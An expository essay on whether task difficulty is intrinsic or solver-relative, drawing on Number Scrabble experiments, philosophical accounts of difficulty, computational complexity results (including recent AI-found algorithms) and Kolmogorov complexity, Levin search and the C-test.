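# Intrinsic and Solver-Relative Notions of Task Difficulty

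## What it means for a task to be difficult

Teachers estimate the difficulty of tasks when they set an exam, psychologists when they build an intelligence test, and computer scientists when they work out how long a computer will take to solve a problem. They usually speak as if difficulty were a property of the task itself. But the same sum is hard for a child and trivial for an accountant, which suggests that a task is difficult only relative to whoever attempts it. Whether difficulty is intrinsic or relative matters in practice, because anyone who ranks people and AI systems on one scale of tasks has to assume some answer.

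Number Scrabble is a convenient test case. Two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9 without repeats, and the first to hold three digits that sum to 15 wins. Suppose Ann opens with 2, Ben answers with 5, and Ann takes 8. Ben then picks 4, which looks sensible because he now needs only a 6. Ann takes the 6, and Ben has lost, because she can now reach 15 with either a 7 (2+6+7) or a 1 (1+6+8) and he can take only one of them.

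Now put the digits in a 3×3 magic square, a grid in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum:

```
2  9  4
7  5  3
6  1  8
```

Exactly eight sets of three different digits sum to 15, and they are the three rows, three columns and two diagonals. Picking a digit therefore amounts to marking a square, and Number Scrabble is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) in another form. Ann took two opposite corners, Ben took the centre and then a third corner, and Ann's move in the last corner threatened both the left column and the bottom row. Any practised player of noughts and crosses knows that trap. Cut the Knot's *The Game of Jam* describes another version, played on a map of nine roads and eight cities, in which a player wins by taking every road through any one city. The roads stand for the squares and the cities for the lines.

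People find the digit version of tic-tac-toe, in which three digits that sum to 15 win, much harder than the grid. Zhang (1993), in *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, had 80 undergraduates play one of four versions against a computer that always moved first and never lost. One version used circles on lines and another used digits. In the other two, large circles contained small shapes or coloured dots, and three circles with a shape or colour in common made a win. The students had to reach ten draws in a row within 50 games. More students succeeded with lines than with any other version. Colours came next, and digits and shapes tied for last. On the grid, it is easy to see that the centre lies on the most lines, and the students tended to take it, which was the right reply to the computer's opening. With digits they preferred large numbers, which seem to reach 15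 faster but don't help.

*Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1998) reports a later experiment with 90 students, in which the digit version was again the slowest to learn. The digit 5 belongs to four winning sets, each even digit to three, and each other odd digit to two. Players can read these counts off the lines in the grid version, but in the digit version they have to work them out by adding up triples. More of the students who learned the digit version simply memorised one safe sequence of moves.

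A task is a general problem, such as choosing a digit that does not lose, given any position in Number Scrabble. An instance is one case of the task, such as the position in which Ben holds 5, Ann holds 2 and 8, and Ben must move. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that works on every instance, such as listing the eight winning sets and checking each possible move against them. A solver is whatever attempts the task, such as a student or a program, together with its design, training, knowledge, tools, and available time and memory. A solver may have several algorithms for the same task, and two solvers may need very different amounts of time or memory to run the same algorithm.

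### Four things called difficulty

"Difficult" has at least four meanings in ordinary use. People call a task difficult when solvers often get it wrong, when solving it takes a lot of time, steps, memory or energy, when it feels effortful, or when it takes a long time to learn, even if it goes smoothly afterwards.

Failure rates, resources used and learning required often rise and fall together, which is why one word serves for all of them, but they can also diverge. In *Difficulty* (forthcoming), the philosopher Malte Hendrickx compares multiplying 12 by 13 with multiplying 1237 by 1923, with pencil and paper allowed. A competent adult can reliably get both right, so the failure rates barely differ. But the schoolbook method takes four single-digit multiplications for the first problem and sixteen for the second, so the second uses far more resources. Both problems require the same learning,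 since an adult who knows the method for one already knows it for the other.

In Zhang's second experiment, a clearer case, the computer now opened in the centre (or with a 5 in the digit version), which changed the safe replies. All 60 students reached ten draws in a row, so the four versions were equally easy if difficulty is measured by failure. But the digit version took more games to learn than the line version, and the difference was highly statistically significant.

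Felt effort also differs from the other notions of difficulty. Hendrickx cites a patient with a brain lesion who reported no mental effort during demanding tasks, and whose bodily measurements supported this report. If difficulty were the feeling of effort, the tasks would have been easy for this patient, but the patient did no better on them than healthy people. In *The Demands of Examination Syllabuses and Question Papers*, Pollitt, Ahmed and Crisp (2007) observed a similar confusion in examining, where people have long talked about how "demanding" an exam is without a clear idea of how demands differ from difficulty.

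Whether difficulty could belong to the task alone depends on what the word means. Felt effort depends on the person doing the task, and failure rate depends on the population attempting it. Resource use is a more promising measure because one can define difficulty as the minimum any solver needs. The amount of practice needed to learn the task is an intermediate case, since one can also define a minimum across learners, but it depends heavily on what the learner may know at the start.

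### Intrinsic and solver-relative difficulty

A task's intrinsic difficulty depends only on the task, not on who attempts it. The claim that tasks have intrinsic difficulty comes in three strengths. The strongest version is that all solvers find a given task equally hard. A more modest version is that all solvers rank tasks in the same order of difficulty, so if one finds chess problems harder than crosswords, every other solver does too. The third is that each task requires a minimum effort from every solver, though some may use more.

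Suppose three tasks take one solver 1, 2 and 3 minutes, and take another 10, 20 and 30. Their times differ, but the order of difficulty is the same. A third solver, who needs 9, 6 and 3 minutes, reverses that order. There may still be a lower bound for each task, if no possible solver could do them in less than 1, 2 and 3 minutes respectively. In that case the tasks themselves determine a minimum difficulty, even though the solvers disagree on which task is hardest. An argument against a shared value therefore doesn't rule out a shared order or a lower bound, and an argument against a shared order doesn't rule out a lower bound.

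At least for simple tasks, some lower bounds apply to every solver. Suppose a hundred cards lie face down, each with a number that could be anything, and the task is to find the largest. A solver that must always be right has to turn over all hundred, however clever it is, because the last card might beat the other ninety-nine. This bound holds for the task as a whole, which covers any hundred cards, but not for a single instance. Given one particular row, a solver that guesses luckily or has seen those cards before can point to the largest without turning any over.

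On the solver-relative view, difficulty is a relation between a task, a solver, and a standard of success. Saying only that Number Scrabble is hard leaves out the solver and the standard. The accountant and the child show why the solver matters. The standard is easier to overlook, but Zhang's first experiment shows that changing it can change whether one version of a game counts as easier than another, even with the same students and games. The colour version was easier than the digit and shape versions when Zhang counted the games that students needed for ten draws in a row, but the three versions did not differ reliably when Zhang counted the games up to the first draw.

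A defender of intrinsic difficulty can accept that difficulty depends on a standard of success but deny that it depends on a solver. Hernández-Orallo (2017) takes roughly this position in *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty*. He treats a task as having many instances and calls a way of acting across them a policy. A policy is acceptable if it does well enough across the instances, and the task's difficulty is the logarithm of the number of computational steps it takes to find the simplest acceptable policy. This definition includes a standard of success but mentions no person, animal or machine. Whether it is really independent of a solver depends on what "simplest" means and on who or what searches for the policy.

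### When two tasks are the same task

If the way a task is presented is part of the task, Number Scrabble and noughts and crosses are two tasks. The students' results are then consistent with the intrinsic view, because one task is harder than the other, just as long division is harder than addition. If a task is only its underlying structure, in this case nine elements and eight winning sets, the two games are one task, which was hard for some students and easy for other, similar students because of how it looked to them. Difficulty then depends on what a solver can readily see, add up or remember, as well as on the structure.

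Zhang's framework separates the "abstract task space", which theorists construct, from the representation that people work with, which is partly on the screen and partly in the head. As psychology, this favours the fine-grained reading, since the students never dealt with the bare structure. But it does not show that difficulty is intrinsic to the task. A single program played the computer's side in all four versions, and because the games are equivalent it needed no separate strategy for digits. So even if the versions count as separate tasks, the students found one harder than another, while choosing moves took the program the same work in each. The line version would even be harder than the digit version for a program that could read digits easily but had to interpret a photograph of the board before playing on the grid.

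The fine-grained reading also needs a limit, because the claim that difficulty is intrinsic has content only if different solvers can share a task's description. Hendrickx imagines a man called George whom a friend asks to pick up a glass of water. He tries to do it with his feet and complains that it is difficult. His friend thinks this is nonsense, and she is right if the task is "pick up a glass", but George is right if it is "pick up a glass with one's feet". If it turns out that George has no arms, they will agree that picking up a glass is difficult for him. Here a fact about the solver determines which way of doing the task counts. To keep difficulty intrinsic, one could add that fact to the task's description ("pick up a glass without arms"), and then add the solver's training, memory and eyesight. Everything would then have an intrinsic difficulty, but only because each task's description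 included the solver.

### Philosophical accounts

Philosophers mostly became interested in difficulty through ethics, where it seems to affect how much credit a success deserves and how much blame a failure deserves. The account that others argue with comes from Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015), which holds that an activity is difficult to the degree that it requires intense effort. Summarising the book in *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) gives the example of tying shoelaces, which is an achievement for Jim, who has only one arm, but not for her. On her account, complexity and the need for skill make an activity difficult only by requiring effort. Conversation in one's native language is complex but not difficult, because it takes no effort. Bradford also holds that difficulty is always relative to whoever is doing the activity. People who call Everest a difficult climb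 mean that it is difficult for human beings, and one can always imagine an alien who would climb it easily.

Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, accepts that difficulty is always relative to somebody but denies that it is always a matter of effort. The footballer Lionel Messi does more difficult things on the pitch than an amateur who tries just as hard. The difficulty ranking of Olympic dives follows the skill each dive requires and has no simple link to exertion. Violinists who are not quite good enough for a piece often gain nothing by trying harder and only become more likely to make a mistake. Bradford replies to some of this that a virtuoso's effortless performance still counts as an achievement because it is difficult relative to the class of talented violinists. Von Kriegstein answers that those other violinists did not give the performance, so if it is an achievement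 at all, it must be one for the virtuoso who did.

Von Kriegstein proposes a second kind of difficulty besides effort, which is a low chance of success for an adult of average capabilities. Carrying furniture downstairs is "hard", in his terms, because it takes a lot of effort, but it is not difficult in this second sense because most people manage it. Hitting a home run is difficult even for a batter who does not strain. The proposal awkwardly implies that winning the lottery is difficult. Von Kriegstein accepts this, but adds that a lottery win is no achievement because the winner did not bring it about competently. He is less sure about a rich child who buys an expensive car, which the average adult could not do but which hardly seems difficult. He suggests counting talents as part of what lets a person do difficult things, and treating wealth as something that makes the thing itself less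 difficult. Any solver has to be distinguished from its tools in a similar way.

Hendrickx objects that rolling a six is unlikely but not difficult, and that people almost always succeed at many difficult things, such as carrying heavy shopping home. He measures difficulty by the minimum share of an agent's capacity for cognitive control (the slow, deliberate steering of thought and action) that the task requires. This explains why practice makes tasks easier. A child adds 5 and 3 by counting on fingers, whereas an adult retrieves the answer automatically, which leaves that capacity free. The account is less secure for physical feats at the limit of strength, because Hendrickx admits that the evidence there is thin. It makes difficulty relative to an agent, the circumstances and a means of doing the task.

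All three of these accounts require a reference agent. Von Kriegstein's is closer to an intrinsic account than Bradford's because it gives the same answer for everybody, but that answer is about the average adult human and would change if the average adult did. Dunkle (2025), in *Difficulty, effort, and ability*, goes further. He notes that people will call a crossword easy even when they have just failed to solve it, and he favours an account on which the difficulty of an action is, roughly, the lowest level of ability that would make success reliable. This definition doesn't mention an agent, but it does need a scale of ability. If the order of difficulty for the same tasks differs between kinds of solver, it is not clear that there is a single such scale.

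The argument from the imaginary alien, which Hendrickx repeats with Superman on Everest, is also weaker than it first appears. It rules out a difficulty value shared by all solvers, because one solver who finds the climb easy is enough. But it doesn't rule out a shared order of difficulty, since Superman may well find Everest more trouble than a small hill. Nor does it rule out a lower bound like the one for the hundred cards, because an alien of any intelligence would still need to turn over every card if it had no other information about the numbers and had to be right every time.

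## Difficulty as computational complexity

Complexity theorists look for lower bounds, like the one for the hundred cards, on every task a computer can do. They measure a task's difficulty by the number of elementary steps an algorithm needs, and above all by how fast that number grows as instances get larger.

### Running time and complexity classes

In 3SUM, a relative of Number Scrabble, the task is to decide whether any three numbers on a list of n integers add up to zero. The obvious algorithm checks every triple. A list of 9 numbers has 84 triples, and a list of n has n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, which grows like n³. A faster algorithm sorts the list first. Then, for each number a, it looks for two others that sum to −a. It starts with the smallest and largest numbers on the list. If their sum is too low, it replaces the smaller with the next number up, and if the sum is too high, it replaces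 the larger with the next number down. This takes at most about n moves for each a, or about n² steps in all.

Either algorithm may find a zero sum immediately, but if there is none it has to run to the end. An algorithm's worst-case running time is the largest number of steps it takes on any instance of size n. Theorists ignore constant factors, which vary from machine to machine, and write O(n²) for a running time that stays below some fixed multiple of n².

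A running time is polynomial if it stays below a fixed multiple of some fixed power of n. It is exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ, which doubles every time n increases by one.

| Steps | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| n² | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

For an input of size 100, a computer running a billion steps per second takes a thousandth of a second to finish an algorithm with n³ steps, but about 40 trillion years to finish one with 2ⁿ steps. At size 10 the two step counts are nearly equal, and at size 5 the exponential algorithm takes fewer steps (32 against 125). Growth rates therefore rank tasks only for large instances.

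The class P contains the yes-or-no tasks that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. An example is 3-SAT, whose instances are formulas such as "(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)", in which every bracket joins three variables or their negations by "or". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, but checking any one takes a single pass through the formula.

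Every task in P is also in NP. A task is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other task in NP translates into it in polynomial time. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls 3-SAT the prototypical NP-complete problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would yield one for every task in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether such an algorithm exists. Fortnow describes it informally in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), on the same blog, as whether everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable.

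### The argument for a shared lower bound

Complexity theory offers an argument for intrinsic difficulty with two premises:

- **Simulation:** a standard machine can simulate every physical solver with only a modest slowdown.
- **Hardness:** some tasks take the standard machine a very large number of steps, whatever program it runs.

If both are true, no physical solver can do those tasks cheaply, whether it is a brain, a company or a data centre.

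The standard machine is usually the one Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes one symbol at a time by following a finite table of rules. "Modest" usually means polynomial. Suppose the machine needs at most t² steps to simulate t steps of any solver, and that some task takes the machine at least 2ⁿ steps on instances of size n. If a solver did the task in t steps, the machine could do it in at most t² steps by simulating the solver. So t² must be at least 2ⁿ, and t at least 2^(n/2). For instances of size 100, the solver would still need at least about 10¹⁵ steps.

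Even if both premises hold, the argument establishes only a lower bound. Solvers can still differ by constant factors and in the power of n, so a task need not be equally difficult for all of them. Their rankings of tasks can also differ. For example, one solver may take n² steps for task A and n³ for task B, while another takes n³ for A and n² for B. Two tasks rank the same way for all solvers only when the gap between them is larger than the slowdown from simulating one solver on another.

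Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that very hard tasks exist. Their time hierarchy theorem implies that a machine with sufficiently more time can do tasks that it cannot do with less. The proof constructs a task that every fast program gets wrong on at least one instance. Each instance is the text of a program, n symbols long. The correct answer is "no" if that program, run on its own text, outputs "yes" within 2ⁿ steps, and "yes" otherwise. An algorithm can find the answer by simulating the program, which takes somewhat more than 2ⁿ steps. Now suppose a program Q could do the task in n³ steps. Meaningless comments can be added to Q's text until n³ is smaller than 2ⁿ. Q then finishes in time when run on its own text, so the correct answer is the opposite of its output, and Q is wrong. The same reasoning rules out every polynomial running time.

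That task is artificial, but theorists have used the theorem to prove that more familiar tasks are hard too. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein extended chess to n × n boards and showed how to translate any task that takes exponential time into a chess position. Therefore, no polynomial algorithm can decide who wins from every position on boards of every size.

### Quantum computers and the simulation premise

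The simulation premise is a claim about physics, so mathematics alone cannot establish it. The best reason to doubt it is Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, which lets a quantum computer factor an n-digit number into primes in polynomial time. The best known method for ordinary computers takes more than polynomial time. If no such method runs in polynomial time, ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum ones with only a polynomial slowdown, and the premise is false as it stands. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers, so this counterexample depends on an unproved lower bound.

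Allowing a larger slowdown repairs the argument. An ordinary computer can simulate t quantum steps in roughly 2ᵗ steps by keeping track of all the numbers that describe the quantum state. The time hierarchy theorem also yields tasks that take an ordinary computer 2^(2ⁿ) steps, so a quantum computer must need roughly 2ⁿ steps for them. Some tasks are therefore hard for quantum solvers too, without any unproved complexity assumption. However, the repaired argument shows this only for tasks that are extremely hard for ordinary computers. For a task that takes an ordinary computer 2ⁿ steps, it implies only that a quantum computer needs about n steps, which is hardly more than the time to read the instance.

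Shor's algorithm also does not directly make NP-complete tasks easy. It uses a repeating pattern in the remainders left when powers of a number are divided by a fixed number, and nobody has found a comparable pattern in 3-SAT.

### Where the hardness premise is proved

The hardness premise is a conjecture for NP-complete tasks, since P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. In a text from about two years earlier that he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch gives two reasons for believing that P and NP differ: many people have tried and failed to find a polynomial algorithm for an NP-complete task, and one such algorithm would put all of NP in P. He finds the second reason more compelling but considers neither a proof.

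On 23 November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related conjecture about algebra that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For the grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. On a larger grid, each way of picking one entry from every row and column gives a product of the picked entries. The permanent is the sum of these products, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of them. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) works out both for the grid with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), which has determinant 0 and permanent 450.

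A matrix can show which workers can do which jobs, with a row for each worker, a column for each job, and a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent of this matrix is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

A 10 × 10 grid already has more than 3.6 million products. Gaussian elimination is a shortcut for the determinant that takes about n³ steps. Anthropic's proof rules out any polynomial shortcut for the permanent that uses only addition and multiplication. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), for some constant c. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, this equals n to the power (log n)^(1/3). The exponent is 2 when n is 256 and only reaches 10 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but it grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial.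 The best known method takes far more operations than this bound, about 2ⁿ according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

This lower bound holds only for solvers that just add and multiply. An ordinary computer can also look at the individual binary digits of a number, and Gil notes that if P equals NP, some trick with those digits must do better than addition and multiplication alone. In an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, as Aaronson explains, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. The determinant therefore quickly shows whether a permanent is odd or even (in Gil's example, 0 and 450 are both even), although no polynomial number of additions and multiplications yields the permanent itself. The lower bound from VP ≠ VNP thus depends on a solver's basic operations but not on its training or ingenuity.

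### Tasks with no best algorithm

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some tasks have no best algorithm, so the running time of the best algorithm cannot define intrinsic difficulty for every task. For every algorithm that solves such a task in T(n) steps, another solves it in at most log T(n) steps on all but finitely many instances. The same is true of the faster algorithm, so the speedups never end.

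Blum's construction allows endless logarithmic speedups, even though repeated logarithms shrink any number to almost nothing, because its running times are enormous. The first algorithm takes roughly a tower of n twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on), the next a tower of n − 1 twos, and the one after that n − 2. Each faster algorithm has more information about small instances built into it. For any algorithm in the series, the tower still exceeds 2ⁿ once n is large enough. These tasks therefore have a lower bound on running time that applies to every solver, even though no algorithm achieves a minimum. Blum built the tasks to have this property, and his theorem gives no reason to think that everyday tasks behave this way.

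### Single instances and stored answers

All of these results are about tasks with infinitely many instances. For a single 3-SAT formula with 10,000 variables, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct, so some program solves the instance in one step, even if nobody knows which. Similarly, for any finite collection of instances, some program solves each one by looking up its answer in a stored list.

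Number Scrabble has at most 5,478 positions, so a program that stores a good move for each will never lose. Chess on the usual board is also finite, so a large enough table would give the best move in every position. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's result does not apply to ordinary chess, because it depends on boards that grow without limit. Chess is therefore no harder than noughts and crosses if difficulty is measured only by worst-case running time.

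A defender of intrinsic difficulty can reply that the table for chess would be far too big to build. Some theorists count the size of the solver as well as its running time. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that a circuit needs at least 10¹²⁵ components to decide the truth of every statement of up to 610 symbols in a simple logical language about whole numbers. Such a circuit would not fit in the known universe even if each component were as small as a proton. Although there are finitely many such statements, no physical solver could store all the answers or work them all out.

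This reply works only when there are too many instances to store. For a single formula or chess position, the stored answer is short, so a measure of difficulty must count the information in the answer or the search needed to find it, as description length and related measures do. A high worst-case running time also does not imply that typical instances are hard, since a few rare instances may cause it.

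### Proved bounds and best known methods

When people call a computing task hard, they often mean that nobody knows a fast method. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps. OpenAI's best method takes n to a power just above 2.25, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). A solver must write down the n² numbers of the result, so the minimum lies somewhere between n² and that figure. The lower bound is proved and can't fall, but the upper bound could drop at any time if someone finds a faster method.

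In October 2026 this happened to three conjectures that theorists had widely trusted. One held that no algorithm for 3SUM could have an exponent below 2. Computational Complexity reports that Anthropic found one that takes O(n^1.9992) steps, along with an O(n^2.9995) algorithm for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the conjectured limit was n³. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n², before counting the new algorithm's constant factors.

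The most prominent of the three was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, in 14 million output tokens (the pieces of text a language model writes). In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow thought it unlikely that anyone would soon disprove a stronger version of the hypothesis, which is now also refuted.

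None of this makes any formula easier to solve in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The improvement also doesn't carry over to all other NP-complete tasks. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities, the best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. NP-complete tasks are equally hard only if we ignore polynomial differences in size.

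Cryptographers use a difficulty scale based almost entirely on the best known methods. A system has a strength of k bits if the best known attack takes about 2ᵏ steps, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets anyone check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), a team that included Leiden researchers designed HAWK to withstand quantum computers. Such computers could use Shor's algorithm to break signatures that depend on factoring.

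On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its researchers had used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find a much better attack on HAWK. The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength, and experts had missed it in years of review, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Halving the number of bits cuts the work by far more than half. A million computers that each perform a billion steps per second would need about 10¹⁶ years for 2¹²⁸ steps, but only about five hours for 2⁶⁴. The same announcement included an attack on a weakened form of the AES cipher that was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, equivalent to a loss of only eight to ten bits.

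The July announcement reduced the computation needed for the best published attack on HAWK, but not the minimum needed for any possible attack. Key strength in bits therefore depends on what attackers know, although cryptographers often quote it as a property of the system. The effort of finding an attack is also separate from the effort of carrying it out. Claude needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to develop and verify the HAWK attack, as The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports, but later attackers can read how it works. The article also reports that researchers had completely broken an earlier candidate for the same kind of standard in about an hour on a laptop.

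Linear programming, a task in P, shows that even the form of a running time can depend on the methods people know. The task is to make one weighted sum as large as possible while keeping others within limits, as when a bakery with limited flour and oven time chooses how much of each product to make to earn the most money. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves such problems in polynomial time. But Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the bound on the method's running time depends on the number of binary digits in the data, as well as on the number of unknowns and limits. If the bakery states its prices to more decimal places, the method may need more arithmetic operations as well as longer ones.

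For decades nobody knew whether the dependence on digits came from linear programming itself or from the available algorithms. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, in which the number of operations depends only on the number of unknowns and limits. This algorithm, one of the OpenAI results listed in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026), showed that the dependence on digits came from the earlier algorithms.

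Another of that day's results gives a lower bound for one way of solving the same task. The possible choices in a linear program form a many-sided solid, and the textbook simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. OpenAI proved that on some solids the shortest such path between two corners exceeds any polynomial bound. A solver that must follow the edges therefore faces a difficulty that other solvers of the task do not. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because the smallest such solid in the proof has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions and working versions of the simplex method don't keep to the edges. They shift the limits slightly before starting, and Huiberts had already helped prove that simplex methods that do this run in polynomial time.

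## Difficulty as description length and search effort

For any single formula or chess position, some short program prints the right answer immediately. The difficulty can lie in finding that program. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently founded algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it. In 1973 Leonid Levin connected program length with the work of finding a program by trial and error.

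### Kolmogorov complexity and Kt

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen reference machine. A million repetitions of "10" have a short program, roughly "print 10 a million times". A typical record of two million coin tosses has no program much shorter than the record, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. For example, there are 2⁴⁰ strings of 40 bits but fewer than 2³⁰ programs shorter than 30 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings has a program that short.

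The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. If y is x itself, K(x|y) is only a few bits, because the program just has to copy its input. It rises to about K(x) when y has nothing to do with x.

K ignores running time, and no algorithm can compute it for every string, since that would require knowing which shorter programs eventually stop and output x. Levin's measure Kt solves both problems by adding the logarithm of the running time:

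Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length + log₂ of the number of steps), over all programs that output x.

One more bit of program therefore costs as much as a doubling of the running time.

Both measures depend on the reference machine, but the invariance theorem limits this dependence for K. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) state the theorem in *Measuring universal intelligence*. For any two general-purpose machines U and V, there is a constant c such that the values of K on U and V differ by at most c for every string. This holds because a program for U also runs on V when preceded by an interpreter that makes V imitate U. The constant is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, one for each direction. For Kt, the interpreter's slowdown also matters. An interpreter that makes every program ten times slower adds about 3.3 to Kt, but one that turns t steps into t² doubles the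 whole time term, so the difference has no fixed limit.

### Levin search

Suppose a solver can check whether an output is a solution but has no idea what a solution looks like. It can't simply run programs one after another, because it would get stuck on the first that never stops. Levin search avoids this with time limits. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Stochastic Tasks*, describes it in phases, numbered from 1:

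1. In phase i, run every program of at most i bits, giving a program of L bits a total of 2^(i−L) steps.
2. Check each output, and stop if one is a solution.
3. Otherwise start phase i + 1, in which each program gets twice as many steps and programs one bit longer get their first step.

If a 12-bit program produces a solution in 2¹⁰ steps, including the check, it fails in phase 21, where it gets only 2⁹ steps, and succeeds in phase 22, where it gets 2¹⁰. The phase number, 22, is the program length plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, which is Kt.

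In the usual format, no program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where each one ends. This limits how many short programs there can be, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total. Phases 1 to 22 together take fewer than 2²³ steps, or about 8.4 million. The total number of steps in the search therefore grows roughly as 2 to the power Kt, about doubling each time Kt increases by 1.

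Levin search is as fast as any other method, up to a constant factor. If a program of L bits finds solutions to a task in T steps, Levin search needs at most about 2^L × T steps, and the factor 2^L doesn't grow with the size of the instance. However, for a program of 1,000 bits, that factor is about 10³⁰¹. This is an upper bound on the steps needed by a solver without any knowledge, and a solver with knowledge may need far fewer.

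### A random password

Suppose a random 40-bit password protects an account. Checking a guess means comparing 40 bits, which takes negligible time. Describing the password takes about 40 bits, since a random string almost certainly has no shorter program. Finding it takes up to 2⁴⁰ guesses, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million guesses per second, the search takes between six and seven days on average.

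Somebody who has a random 40-bit password written on a note needs only one guess, and the conditional complexity of the password given the note is a few bits. If the note contains only the first 30 bits, at most 1,024 guesses remain. These cases differ only in what the solver knows. All solvers that know nothing about the password need at least about half a trillion guesses on average, however clever they are. François Chollet's formula for the difficulty of generalising also starts from conditional description length.

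Feedback can remove the difficulty too. If the account confirmed each bit separately, 40 guesses would reveal the whole password, although its description length would still be 40 bits. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, considers a similar task, in which an agent has to guess a sequence of actions and gets a reward for each correct one. The program "guess randomly until reward" is adequate for this task and doesn't need to contain the sequence.

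### The C-test

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used Kt to build an intelligence test, the C-test. Each question gives the start of a series of letters and asks for the next one. They graded the series by the complexity of the simplest pattern that generates them:

| Difficulty | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … | d |

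The first series moves forward three letters at a time. The second alternates between two series, one running backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other forwards in steps of two (a, c, e, g). The test designers used only series in which no other pattern was close in complexity to the simplest one. This made the right answer less debatable and reduced the influence of the reference machine, although Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that it did not fully solve either problem.

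The difficulties ran from 7 to 14, because the designers found series below 7 trivial and series above 14 very challenging. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) reports that people's success rates correlated with the difficulty values, and that their overall scores correlated with their IQ test scores. This is some evidence that description length and running time capture part of what people find hard. But the experiment was preliminary, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) themselves call the procedure amateur in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*.

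The difficulty values also depend on knowing the order of the alphabet, which everyone who took the test did. To a solver that saw the letters as 26 arbitrary symbols, "a, d, g, j, m" would be five unrelated items. Listing them would take about 24 bits, whereas a program that used the order of the alphabet would first need about 88 bits to state it. The shortest program would therefore be the list, and the series would have no pattern to continue.

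A computer program gave a less favourable result for the scale. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe presented a student project, a program of about 960 lines that took ordinary IQ tests. It checked number and letter series for a few common patterns, such as a constant difference or ratio between neighbouring terms. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, it solved some C-test series with high difficulty values and could score slightly better than people overall. It did not need to search through all possible programs, because its programmer already knew what kinds of pattern such tests use.

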